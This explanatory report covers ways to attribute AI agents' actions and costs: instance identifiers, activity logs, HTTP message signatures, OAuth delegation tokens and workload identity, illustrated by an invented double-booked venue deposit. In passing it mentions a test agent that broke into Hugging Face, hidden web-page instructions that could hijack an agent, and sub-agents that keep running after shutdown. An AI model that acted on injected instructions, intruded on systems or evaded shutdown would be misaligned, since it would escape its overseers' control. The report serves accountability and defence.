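# Attributing actions and resource use to AI agents through identifiers and logging

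## What does it mean to trace an action or a cost to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system, usually a language model joined to tools and a control program, that pursues a goal with little supervision. Agents already search the web, send email, write code and buy things, using accounts, passwords and payment cards that belong to somebody else. Records of what they do therefore usually name the account and often leave out the agent. Attribution means connecting an action or a charge to the agent that caused it, and then to the people behind that agent. According to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific assessment of AI risks, investigators need to know after an accident which system was responsible and on whose authority it was acting. The technical methods for finding this out were then at an early stage, and it was too soon to tell whether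 they would work at scale.

An invented example shows why tracing is difficult. An employee asks her firm's booking agent to find a venue for a one-day conference and pay the deposit. The agent starts two sub-agents, each of which handles part of the task. One searches a dozen venue websites, and the other fills in a card form to pay. All three agents use the same language model, which runs on another company's computers. They access it with the firm's single API key, a secret string sent with each request that identifies the account to bill. Two days later, the firm finds that it has paid deposits to two venues for the same date.

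| Who | What their records hold | What their records lack |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider, which hosts the language model | The text of each call and reply, the time, a session number, the firm's account | What the agent went on to do with the replies |
| The firm, which runs the agent | Its instructions and settings, and whatever it chose to log of the three agents' steps | What happened inside the websites, and every step it did not log |
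| The venue websites | The requests that reached them, the network address, the form entries | Whose agent it was, and often whether it was an agent at all |
| The bank | Two card payments, with amounts, times and payees | Which agent entered the card number, and why |
| The cloud company, which rents the firm the machine for the agent's control program | Machine hours and network traffic on the firm's account | What any of it was for |

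With all five sets of records on one desk, the story would come out easily enough. Nobody has them on one desk.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this split, starting with the person an agent has harmed. The victim has the messages or the traffic but cannot tell from them which company's model the agent was using, or which customer's account. The model's host has the account and the text of the calls but cannot tell what happened outside its own systems. When an agent from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, each company noticed its own half of the incident, and they could attribute the attack only once their investigations connected. Chocron and colleagues note that human attackers leave the same scattered evidence, and that investigators with time and legal powers do trace individual cases to the end. They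 worry that agents will produce incidents faster than people can investigate them one at a time.

### The agent and the people around it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by an Australian government department, divides an agent into three parts. The model is the language model, which takes in and produces text and does the planning. The harness is the program around the model. It turns the model's text into an action, such as opening a page or submitting a form, feeds the outcome back as new text, and repeats. The scaffold adds memory and access to particular tools. In the venue case, the model provider runs the model, while the harness and scaffold run on the machine that the firm rents.

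The aim is usually to trace an action or a cost to an agent instance, which is one running copy of an agent with its own task, memory and permissions. The venue job has three instances. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare instances to the process IDs that an operating system uses to distinguish running copies of the same program. Identifying only the model would narrow the search very little, since many other firms may be using the same model at the same moment.

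The literature uses several names for the people and companies involved, so this report uses one for each. The employee, whose instructions the agent carries out, is the user. The firm, which runs the agent and holds the account with the model provider, is the operator. Chocron and colleagues also use "operator" this way, but they call the model provider the "vendor".

Sources define "deployer" differently. Reid and colleagues use "deploying organisation" for the organisation that puts the agents to work, which here is the firm. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define the deployer as the entity that operates an AI system and serves it to users, including a company that serves only a bare model for customers to build into agents. By that definition, the deployer in the venue case is the model provider, and the firm is one of its users. In *IDs for AI Systems*,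 Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note that deployers can also form chains. For example, one company may run a system for a second company, which modifies it and serves it to a third party. How these roles are divided matters for tracing because it affects what each company can record. If the firm had bought a finished booking agent from the model provider, the provider would both host the model and run the harness, and its records could cover the tool use as well as the text.

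### Four questions that look like one

The question "Which agent did this?" can mean at least four things, and each has a different answer in the case of the two deposits. Suppose the first venue's website was slow to confirm, so the booking agent treated the booking as failed and told the payment sub-agent to try the second choice.

1. Which instance acted? The payment sub-agent, both times.
2. Whose account paid? The firm's: its card for the deposits, its API key for the model calls, its cloud account for the machine.
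3. Who is legally answerable? Possibly the firm, possibly others, depending on contracts and on who was careless.
4. What would not have happened without the agent? The second deposit. Somebody at the firm would have paid the first one by hand.

Identifiers and logs help most directly with the first two. An identifier on the payment request shows which instance sent it, and a billing record shows which account was charged. Neither shows that the mistake was made by the booking agent, an instance that never used the card form.

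Reid and colleagues make a coarser distinction between causal attribution (which agent caused an outcome) and principal attribution (who authorised the agent's action). They say causal attribution can fail in three ways. The record may be incomplete. The record may be complete, but the decisive step may still be hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions, in which case it can only be attributed to the participating agents as a group. They treat the first two as problems that better record-keeping can solve, which seems too optimistic about the second, since the record is already complete and someone still has to interpret it. Researchers who build automatic fault-finding methods treat that interpretation as a separate problem. One such method, *CoLFA* (2026), is scored separately on identifying the responsible agent and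 the decisive step, and the step must match the human annotation exactly.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a company or a human being has to answer for it, and there may be several candidates. Chan, Wei and colleagues mention the employee who uses the agent, the managers who review its actions and the corporation that employs them all. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call tying every AI action to some human principal "thin" identification. This comes before any finding of liability but does not settle it, because a court that knows whose agent it was may still find that this person did nothing wrong.

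Arbel and colleagues think the law will need more than this. They argue that because owners cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do, the law should also be able to impose consequences on agents themselves, which would require sorting them into lasting units with coherent goals. They call this "thick" identification. It differs from telling instances apart, because seventeen copies of one agent may share a single goal, or a few of them may be working against each other. The proposal assumes that agents have goals stable enough for a penalty to influence. Other legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, hold that the law only has to decide how to divide rights and duties among human beings. The dispute makes no practical difference in the venue case, because the payment sub-agent ceased to exist when its task ended and left nothing to confiscate.

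The fourth question is the hardest to answer from records because it compares what happened with something that did not happen. A log can show that the agent sent a payment, but even a detailed log can't show whether the firm would have spent the money anyway. Answering that requires a judgment about the firm.

### Why an account name is not enough

The model provider's bill shows one account for all three instances and for every other task the firm's agents ran that day. As Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out, user accounts separate the activity of different users' systems but not of systems within the same account. API keys identify a user or a device, and only at the service that issued them. The firm uses different credentials for the venue website and the model provider, and nothing in either credential links the two.

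Other familiar labels have similar limits. An OAuth token lets a program act within somebody's account at one service. According to Chan and colleagues' infrastructure paper, it cannot connect an agent's activity across several services or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Network addresses change, and unrelated people share them.

This matters more because the instances on one account don't all behave alike. Their instructions differ, one may malfunction, and an attacker may take one over. If a venue's web page contained hidden instructions for visiting agents to book at once, the search sub-agent would read them, but the firm's other agents might never see them. A provider that knows only the API key can either suspend the whole firm or do nothing.

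Sharing a person's login is worse than sharing a key. If the payment sub-agent signs in as the employee, every later log shows the employee signing in. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes this as a common workaround that destroys attribution where it matters most, because nobody downstream can tell the agent's actions from the person's. An investigator who finds a gap in a log at least knows that something is missing, but here she finds the employee named for what the agent did.

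Within a single firm, fixing attribution failures mostly takes effort. Reid and colleagues trace failures of principal attribution to shared credentials, to agents that serve several people without recording whose task is whose, and to identity systems that do not link an agent to an accountable owner. They think mature standards can already close these gaps. Attribution across firms also requires the firms to build a way to link their logs, because each firm keeps its own.

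### Visibility

Much of the work on this problem builds on the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues that defined "deployer" broadly. They defined visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. They wanted this information partly because stopping a harmful agent may require stopping its sub-agents too, and there were no methods for determining when an agent had created one. They proposed three measures.

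An agent identifier is a label on an agent's outputs or requests that shows an agent is involved, or which one. It might be a line in the payment sub-agent's request to the venue, visible to the venue and perhaps to the bank. Deciding exactly what the label should point to is itself a design problem.

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, normally with software, and stopping or flagging anything that looks wrong. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools, because the decision has to be immediate. A monitor at the firm could have held the second deposit until the employee confirmed it. Monitoring does not require anyone to keep the data afterwards, which matters to customers who do not want a supplier storing their business data.

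Activity logs are records of selected inputs and outputs, stored for later use. The operator, the model provider or a website can keep them. The operator's or model provider's log may better show how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the website's log may better show the effects of the tool itself.

Chan and colleagues began with deployers because a company that runs an AI system can already see its inputs and outputs, so it can label, check or store them without anyone else's help (though it may choose not to store them, out of respect for its customers' privacy). This doesn't cover people who download a model and run an agent on their own or rented machines. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post that summarises the paper, Chan concedes that visibility is much harder in those cases. He suggests that cloud companies could look into unusually large uses of computing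 power, and that a bank could demand a digital signature that uniquely identifies the agent. The paper itself offers a range of options but doesn't urge anyone to adopt them immediately, partly because if agents come to do a large share of a person's business, records of what the agents do would amount to nearly a full record of that person.

### Why count resources agent by agent

The most obvious reason to trace costs to an agent is billing. One user request can set off a cascade of agents, each consuming tokens (the fragments of text by which providers meter their models), possibly from several providers. *InterSAGE* (2026) notes that unless metering takes account of identity, costs are attributed to API keys rather than to the agents or people who authorised the work. The sums can be large. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) logged tokens for each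 agent in teams of coding agents, and the first round of one worked example cost $417.97 at list prices. Two runs with similar token totals can also differ several-fold in price, because text that the provider has already stored costs far less to process than new text.

Tracing costs can also help find faults. A total for the whole venue job combines the search, the payment and any retries. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of such accounting, recommends assigning cost to the task, the run, the single event and the agent that executed it, to show where in a run the money went. If the search sub-agent used nine-tenths of the tokens, somebody should look at it. But this only locates the spending, and the booking agent's mistake about the missing confirmation may have used almost no tokens. Automatic fault finding also adds to the cost, mostly through the text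 it reads. In the *CoLFA* tests, input made up more than 86% of the tokens used by every method.

The remaining motive is control. An agent needs computing power and usually money to do anything, so a budget that limits what one instance may use also limits what it can do. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting the number of sub-agents, the rate of calls and resource use, partly to contain sub-agents that keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. Arbel and colleagues make a broader argument, which they call the resource constraint thesis, that if agents depend on resources whatever their goals, a legal system that can take resources away has leverage over them. Their claim is about agents that control assets over long periods, so it only loosely supports a token limit on a booking agent that runs for twenty minutes.

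A limit on an agent's resource use covers only what somebody measures. If a search sub-agent emails twelve venues for quotations and the manager of each venue spends an hour preparing one, the accounts of the firm using the agent include the cost of twelve short emails but not the managers' twelve hours of work.

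## What should an agent's identifier point to?

Suppose the payment sub-agent had attached an identifier to the form it sent to the second venue. Someone would have had to decide in advance whether the identifier stood for the language model, the product, the firm's account with the model provider, the single running copy that filled in the form, or a series of copies that continue one another's work. Each choice would help an investigator with a different part of the double booking.

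| The label points to | With it, an investigator could | She still could not |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Look up the model's known faults and ask whether other companies' agents had the same trouble | Tell the firm's agents from any other agents that use the model |
| The product: the booking agent as a named piece of software with a version number | Find its documentation and get a faulty version withdrawn everywhere | Tell which customer's copy paid, or which sub-agent |
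| The customer account | Contact the firm, or ask the model provider to suspend it | Separate the three agents from one another, or from the firm's other work that day |
| The agent instance | See that one payment sub-agent sent both forms | Get from there to the booking agent, unless something links the two |
| A chain of continuing instances | See that a booking agent restarted overnight is the one that ordered the first deposit | Tell which run in the chain made the mistake |

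*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls attributes that several agents may share partial identifiers, such as the model hash, a fingerprint of the model's files. Adding an exact version number doesn't help much. Arbel and colleagues open their article with an invented story in which a household's AI assistants speed up its internet connection by using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. An AI that gave its product name and exact build number had authorised one of the routings, but nobody admits to running that AI.

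The instance is the most exact of the five, but it is often short-lived. If the second venue wanted to block whoever had double-booked it, the payment sub-agent's identifier would be useless, because that sub-agent had already ended. The venue would need the account or the firm. An investigator looking for the fault would need the instance, because the account is too coarse. No single target serves both purposes, and most of the proposals attach several kinds of information to one label.

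### The case for identifying instances

*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal. It defines an ID as containing an identifier, a unique string that refers to one instance of a system, and attributes, which are any information about that instance. It compares an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to records about the whole type. The proposed identifier has two parts, one shared by every instance of a system and one unique to the instance.

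The paper uses "instance" to mean roughly one user and one history of interaction, such as a single chat session. It chooses this unit because instances of the same system don't all behave alike. What happened earlier in one session is good evidence about what that session will do next, and normally has no effect on other sessions. The exception is when two instances communicate or change something they share, such as a user's bank account. The three agents in the venue case exchange messages and share a company card, so an identifier for the payment sub-agent alone would miss much of what shaped its behaviour.

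Links are meant to fill that gap. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that the company running the system include three attributes with an instance's ID: a system card (a document that describes the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instances that created it and those it created. In their example, a user tells an agent to run fraudulent phone calls, and the agent starts sub-agents, perhaps with several different AI companies. The telephone service stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records. After victims complain, the police take those IDs to the companies and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might get the same result more slowly by tracing network addresses, and that a scammer could pick a company that issues no IDs.

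An agent's user has little reason to volunteer an ID, so the parties the agent deals with have to ask for one. Governments could make banks ask for an ID when an AI system moves a large sum. Online services could limit how many requests they accept from agents without one, and big companies could refuse to deal with such agents. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, and they think agents without IDs should still get some access. They think the case for IDs is strongest for large payments and contact with people. The booking agent's team contacted people and paid a conference deposit, which may count as large.

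The paper also concedes a good deal:

- An attacker who uses someone else's ID could cause investigators to accuse an innocent user, so an ID should not be the only evidence. (This is why the ID needs cryptographic protection.)
- People who run a model themselves have no provider to issue an ID. They would need a simple way to get one, or services that demand IDs would shut them out.
- Those who receive an ID may ignore it or misread it, and the attached information may be wrong. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card.
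- Users can lend an ID, or use it to buy something and hand the goods to someone else.
- Records tied to an ID can reveal the user behind the agent.

Their discussion of implementation describes another limit. A user can run two hosted instances and merge the answers with her own program, and neither provider would notice that a third system existed.

### What travels with the identifier

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues leave the target open and treat it as one of three design choices.

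The designer could attach the identifier to every output, or only to those that matter, such as a purchase. An image could carry it as a watermark, and a request to a website could carry it as an extra line of text. Labelling the payment form would take almost no effort, but labelling every page the search sub-agent opened would mostly produce clutter.

The designer also decides who can see the identifier. For a payment, that could be the bank, the payee, the company that runs the payment software, or any combination of them. Other agents may also need to see it for anyone to detect problems that arise between agents.

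Identifiers also differ in how specific they are. One that showed only that an agent was involved would have let the second venue ask for a human's confirmation before taking the deposit, but an investigator could not have used it to find out whose agent it was.

The paper calls the information attached to an identifier an agent card and sorts it into three groups. The first covers the underlying system's test results, past incidents and the components it depends on. The second covers the instance's goal, tools and permissions, who or what created it, and whether it has a set lifetime. The third names the people and companies involved, including the user, the developers and the supplier of computing power. For the payment sub-agent, the most useful entry would be that another agent created it. A full card takes a lot of work to compile and is intrusive, so the paper suggests including more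 detail for riskier activities.

A2A, a protocol for communication between agents that Google published in 2025, uses the same name, "Agent Card", for something different. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe it as a structured file in which an agent declares its capabilities and how callers must authenticate. Other agents read it to decide whether to delegate a task to that agent. Nothing in the paper's description covers who created the instance or what it has done.

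According to *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), A2A repeats an older mistake when it identifies an agent by the address of its card. FIPA, a specification from the late 1990s, put an agent's network addresses inside its identifier. When the agent moved, its identity changed, and anyone reading the old logs had to guess whether two names referred to the same agent.

The 2024 agent card mixes very different kinds of facts, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues, separates into three mechanisms.

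Identity binding links an AI agent to a legal person, either a human being or a company, who can be held accountable for it. The first step is to verify that person's identity, and the second is to link the identity to an agent instance or to its actions. A number plate similarly links a car to its registered keeper. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and release it to the other party only if there was a dispute. Binding every action this way may not be feasible, since linking each mouse click to a person is probably impractical. Whether groups of actions would be a better unit is an open question.

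Certification covers claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval. An auditor might certify that the firm's payment sub-agent cannot spend more than a set sum without that approval. These claims can go out of date as an agent keeps running, and certifiers can be careless. The paper gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and cites evidence that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

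The agent ID is the string that identifies the instance, along with any attached bindings and certificates. It is useful to keep these three apart because one can fail when the others don't. The venue might know which instance paid but not who owns it, or it might know the owner but hold a certificate that had been out of date for a month.

### Copies, restarts, new models and sub-agents

An agent is software, so a firm can duplicate it, stop it, or rebuild it around a different model. An identifier scheme needs a rule for each case.

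Suppose the firm copies the booking agent after it has compared the dozen venues, so that one copy can bargain with the first choice while the other bargains with the second. The copies can now act independently, so Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own ID, with a link to the ancestor. It also helps to record the time of the split. An investigator has to read the original's records as well as the copy's, because both copies inherited any error made before the split. Providers may also fail to detect a copy. If a user pastes an old conversation into a new session, the provider will issue an identifier with no link to the old one. Providers could search one user's sessions for similar inputs, but Chan and colleagues think such invasive checks may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

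Copying also defeats any identifier that the agent keeps among its own files. Zhao and Zhao (2026) point out in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* that if someone copies the agent's directory to two servers, both copies hold the same identifier. In their design, each authorised move to a new machine raises a counter, and the programs that carry out the agent's actions reject requests with an old number, so at most one copy can act as the original. The counter doesn't stop a malicious copy that has its own working passwords, because that copy can act without going through those programs.

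A restart looks similar but needs a different rule. Suppose the firm's machine crashes after the first deposit, and the booking agent reloads its saved memory the next morning. Chan and colleagues tentatively favour keeping the old ID, because the agent's earlier incidents and context still help to explain its behaviour. The alternative is to issue a new ID that links to the old one. If the ID stays the same, the record should at least show when each run began, so that an investigator can tell whether the mistake came before or after the crash. A drawback of keeping the ID is that the history attached to it grows with every restart, and so reveals more about the user.

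Permissions are a separate problem because the employee who authorised the booking may have changed jobs by the time the agent resumes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks organisations to decide whether the credentials of an agent that outlives its user's session should expire, transfer or require fresh authorisation. The restart rule can also fail if one saved state is loaded twice, because both resulting agents will look like legitimate restarts unless something checks whether the other is still running.

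The sources disagree most about whether an agent's identifier should change when its underlying model does. Chan and colleagues think the system part of the identifier should change, because the agent's behaviour may change with the model. Zhao and Zhao treat the model as a replaceable part. They define a persistent agent as the combination of its identity record, its memory and its "body", their word for the code, prompts, tools and policies around the model. They report moving one established agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude with its identity, memory, code version and old task numbers intact. This shows that the records can survive the move, though they say it does not show equivalent behaviour.

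A version field can accommodate both views. The instance keeps its identifier, and a dated entry shows which model it used. Chan and colleagues' two-part string allows this, since the system part can change while the instance part stays the same. But everyone who trusted the agent because of its old model has to check again. The Singapore document therefore calls for organisations that deploy agents to repeat attestation, a formal check of what the agent is, when the agent or its model changes. The field is also only as accurate as the provider's announcements. If the provider updates the model without changing its name, the firm will unknowingly record the wrong version.

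Sub-agents are the easiest case to describe but probably the most work to implement. Each needs its own identifier, a link to the booking agent, and a list of its own tools and permissions, because the payment sub-agent has the card form and the search sub-agent does not. If a sub-agent inherited the booking agent's identifier, both deposits would look like the booking agent's work. Reid and colleagues called in August 2026 for persistent identifiers that separate individual instances, "not just agent types or models", so that investigators can attribute actions even among otherwise identical agents. If the firm had started two identical payment sub-agents, one for each venue, their identifiers might be the only way to tell them apart in the records.

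The same framework calls for each identifier to be linked to a named owner who oversees the agent. This takes little bookkeeping for a twenty-minute job with three agents, but if an agent starts hundreds of sub-agents a day, the firm has to store hundreds of identifiers and links long after the sub-agents have stopped running. If a sub-agent runs on another company's model, that company sees only a new session unless the firm's software passes the link along.

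### Objections to identifying instances

Arbel and colleagues want "thick" identification so that the law can penalise agents themselves. The instance is the wrong unit for this, because if several instances pursue one goal, punishing one of them would penalise only part of the agent.

Their alternative is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that identifiable people own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. An action would legally count as the corporation's only if it carried a digital certificate unique to that corporation. An AI manager could give limited permissions to other AIs. Because the corporation would own the money and computing power that these AIs need, the authors expect managers to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Badly run corporations would waste their resources and disappear. The remaining corporations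 would have stable goals, and the law could act on them.

This is a prediction about how a market would settle, and nobody has run such a market. It also doesn't help an investigator work out which agent acted. In the venue case, an A-corp's certificate would lead to an owner, much as the customer account already leads to the firm, but it would not show which of three agents had misread a slow confirmation. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to audit and monitor their sub-agents, which will be hard for a manager who can't tell them apart. Instances would still need their own identifiers in addition to the corporation's.

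A more practical objection is that instances are too short-lived. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) warns that permanently tying an agent to a network address, a device, an application instance or a model instance would make its identity depend on temporary conditions. It proposes distinguishing the lasting "logical" agent from wherever it is running. A customer who has dealt with the same booking agent for a year would probably still consider it the same agent after its machine restarted.

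Much of this dispute is about what information to put in the identifier and what to leave in the records it links to. Chan and colleagues observe in a footnote that once IDs link to their ancestors, other ways of defining an instance's boundaries are equivalent for the purposes of an ID. If each run has its own identifier, someone can follow the links to reconstruct the whole chain, but a single identifier for the chain can't later be split into runs that nobody recorded. That favours identifying instances, provided that the links exist. A session that a user starts by pasting in an old conversation has no such links, so anyone who relies on identifiers will see a new agent with a clean history.

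## How can a service check who stands behind an agent's request?

An identifier doesn't establish who sent a request unless the service can check it. For decades, web requests have carried a User-Agent line that names the program sending them, but any program can put anything there. Amazon's terms now require AI agents to identify themselves with a similar snippet of text. When Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from buying on its site in 2026, one of its complaints was that Muse did not identify itself. An Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece, *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, compares the snippet to a visitor giving a name at a door that nobody is watching. Muse could easily start sending the snippet, but so could any program impersonating Muse.

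Public-key signatures let strangers test such claims. A program generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. To sign a message, it feeds the message and the private key into a formula that produces a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can run a second formula to test whether the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message. The test fails if even one character has changed. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one, so the firm can give its public key to every website without enabling any of them to sign in its name. A password lacks this protection because a website has to receive it to check it. The website still has to find out whose public key it has, and the schemes differ mainly in who vouches for that.

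### One payment, step by step

The first deposit in the venue case can serve as an example, if we assume that the firm and the venue have both adopted the latest proposals, which is optimistic for 2026.

1. The employee signs in to the firm's authorisation server, a program that decides who may do what, and approves the task. The server issues the booking agent an access token. This is a signed string which states that the agent acts for her and may search for venues and pay deposits of up to £2,000 until six o'clock.
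2. The booking agent starts the payment sub-agent. Identity software on the firm's machine checks which program has started and gives it a short-lived credential of its own.
3. The booking agent's token and the sub-agent's credential go to the authorisation server, which returns a narrower token. It allows the sub-agent to pay one named venue within the next ten minutes, and nothing else.
4. The sub-agent fills in the form, attaches the narrower token and signs the request with a private key. The firm publishes the matching public key on its own website.
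5. The venue's website fetches the public key and checks the signature on the request. It then checks that a server it trusts signed the token, that the token has not expired, and that it covers this payment to this venue.

The second deposit would pass all the same checks. The booking agent has mistaken a slow confirmation for a failure, so it requests another token, this time for the second venue. The payment is within the agent's permissions, so the server issues the token. The second venue then receives a correctly signed request from an agent that acts for the employee.

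A valid signature shows that someone who controlled the key signed the parts of the request it covers. It does not show who sent this copy, because a signed request can be copied and resent. It also does not show which language model chose the venue or whether the employee wanted a second booking. Even a booking agent hijacked by hidden instructions on a web page could produce a valid signature, because it still has its keys. But the venue knows which firm to ring, and if the signature covers the whole form, the firm can't easily claim that a stranger filled it in.

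### Signed web requests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests, in 2024. Web Bot Auth, an IETF working group, is adapting it for crawlers and AI agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the group's protocol. Meunier and Major work for Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, and for Google. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working text that expires within six months and may change completely before then.

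A signed request carries three extra lines. The first gives the web address where the sender publishes its public keys. The second lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, when the signature becomes valid and expires, and a fingerprint of the key. The third is the signature itself. The website fetches the keys from the address, finds the one that matches the fingerprint and uses it to check the signature.

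The identifier in this scheme is the web address, so the firm can replace its keys without losing its reputation. It publishes a new key beside the old one and later removes the old one. But a website can't rely on the address in a request until it has fetched that address and found a key there that fits the signature. Meunier and Major also require websites to store each key together with the address it came from. Otherwise an impostor could publish a key at his own address, wait for the website to store it, and then sign a request that gives the firm's address. The website would find a stored key that fit the signature and attribute the request to the firm. The firm would never find out, because nobody had contacted its address.

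The minimum signature covers only the destination website's name and the sender's key address, which is too little to protect the deposit. Encryption hides the request in transit, but somebody at an intermediary that decrypts traffic might copy it. They could then attach the same signature to a different form and send it to the same venue until the signature expired (the recommended limit is 24 hours). The sub-agent can also sign the page address and the type of request, but the amount and card details are in the body of the message. To protect those, it has to add a fingerprint of the body and sign that too. The draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and computing the fingerprint would force agents to hold whole uploads in memory.

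Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, wrote on an IETF mailing list that he and a colleague worried the mechanism might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection.

A valid check therefore proves that somebody who held a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. It doesn't prove that the same party sent this copy of the message, or that the agent is honest or has permission. The protocol isn't designed to stop a sender from abandoning an address and starting again at another. Meunier and Major wrote it for honest operators who want websites to recognise their programs. If a thief takes the private key, the firm can only remove the public one from its list and wait for each website to refresh its copy. In the draft's example, websites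 may keep a copy of the list for a day.

The scheme also may not show which agent signed, because all the firm's agents could share one address. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys and addresses for agents that a company wants to tell apart, but they also advise against long-lived unique keys, which would make people easier to track. The venue would probably learn the name of a firm or a product, but would not learn that payment sub-agent number two had filled in the form.

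If the firm had bought its booking agent from a supplier that signs for all its customers, the venue might not learn the firm's name. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) describes Cloudflare's example of this problem, in which an assistant named Ezra runs errands for four clients. A shop cannot prove which client authorised a disputed purchase. A bank that catches one client guessing passwords can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

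### Delegation tokens

Meunier and Major leave delegation out of their protocol. Most proposals for handling it start from OAuth's account-access tokens. OAuth Token Exchange, which the IETF published in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another. The program sends the authorisation server a token for the person it acts for and, optionally, a second token for the party that will act on that person's behalf. The request can also name the target service and the access requested there. The server applies its own rules and either refuses or returns a new token.

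The new token can take two forms. In impersonation, it carries only the employee's name, and the venue cannot distinguish the agent from her. This reproduces the trouble with shared logins. In delegation, the token keeps her as the subject and adds an entry named "act", for actor. Simplified, the payment sub-agent's token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://venue.example",
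  "sub": "employee-4417",
  "scope": "deposit:pay",
  "exp": 1795000000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-subagent-2",
    "act": { "sub": "booking-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first two lines give the server that issued the token and the website the token is for. The next three give the person the agent acts for, what the agent may do, and when the permission ends, in seconds since 1970. The outer "act" entry identifies the current actor, and the one inside it identifies the agent that passed on the authority.

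Under the standard, the venue may base its decision only on the token's main entries and the current actor. The earlier actors are listed for information, but they may be the most valuable part to an investigator, since here they lead from the sub-agent that paid to the booking agent that made the mistake. She has to trust the authorisation server's record of the sequence, because the agents did not each sign their own handover. The format also does not require authority to be reduced at each step. If the firm's server has lax rules, the sub-agent could receive all the authority the booking agent had.

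A valid token proves that the authorisation server issued it for this website, that nobody has altered it since, and that the permission has not expired. It is good evidence that the employee, or an administrator acting for her, allowed payments of this kind. It does not prove that the payment sub-agent is presenting it, because anyone who copies an ordinary OAuth token can use it. A draft submitted to the IETF in July 2026 would bind each token to a key that the program holds, using the same HTTP signatures as Web Bot Auth, so a thief would need the private key as well as the token.

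Even a token protected against theft can be accepted in the wrong context. An individual draft submitted to the IETF describes "context diversion", in which a website accepts genuine credentials for a different task, agent or customer than the intended one. A token for last month's conference might be used to pay for this one if the website checked only the signature and the employee's name. To prevent this, the draft would have websites accept an agent only when its grant of authority, its proof that it holds the key, the connection and the evidence of freshness all relate to the same interaction, which is a lot for a conference venue's website to check.

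The hardest part of the example is the venue's trust in the firm's authorisation server. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms were designed for a single trust domain (systems under one administration) and a small number of handovers. These mechanisms do not adequately express, limit or verify authority that agents pass to other agents across company boundaries. The draft states requirements but does not yet provide a solution.

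Business software has a partial answer in the Identity Assertion Authorization Grant, which its promoters also call Cross App Access. It routes an agent's connection to an application through the identity provider that already handles the company's logins. SC Media's *No more blind trust*, which relies on an employee of Okta, which sells such identity services, presents this as a way to fill a gap in administrators' logs. The logs now show that an employee signed in, but usually not that an application then granted her agent a token. Okta counts 25 companies among the early adopters. The method suits a firm and an application that already have an arrangement, but an employee's agent may find a service her firm has never heard of.

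Older technology can also interrupt the record of who authorised whom. When the IETF's identity specialists discussed auditing, Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which one step uses a browser cookie, an API key or a home-made session token. If the venue's booking page accepts only an ordinary customer login, that record does not reach the venue.

Governments face a similar gap. At a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well existing public infrastructure supports the checks a service should make before it lets an agent act. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, she rated authenticating the person who approves an action as strong, establishing on whose behalf the agent acts as partial, and proving that somebody may represent a company as weak. Confirming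 that a specific action lies within the agent's authority was still "to be built". The venue needs this last check most, and it also depends most on how precisely the employee stated her wishes.

### Workload identity

In the second step of the example, identity software gave the new sub-agent its own credential. Engineers usually identify a running program, which they call a workload, by putting a password in its files, but anyone who copies the files also gets the password. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open specification, avoids this by having the machine confirm the program's identity.

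An administrator first writes a rule, for example that any program running from a certain packaged copy of the software, under a certain system account, gets the name `spiffe://firm.example/agents/payment`. When a program starts and requests its identity, software on the same machine checks the program's details through the operating system. If they match the rule, the program receives a certificate or token with that name, typically valid for an hour or less. Other programs check the certificate or token against the public keys of `firm.example`, the trust domain. Two firms can verify each other's programs by exchanging those keys.

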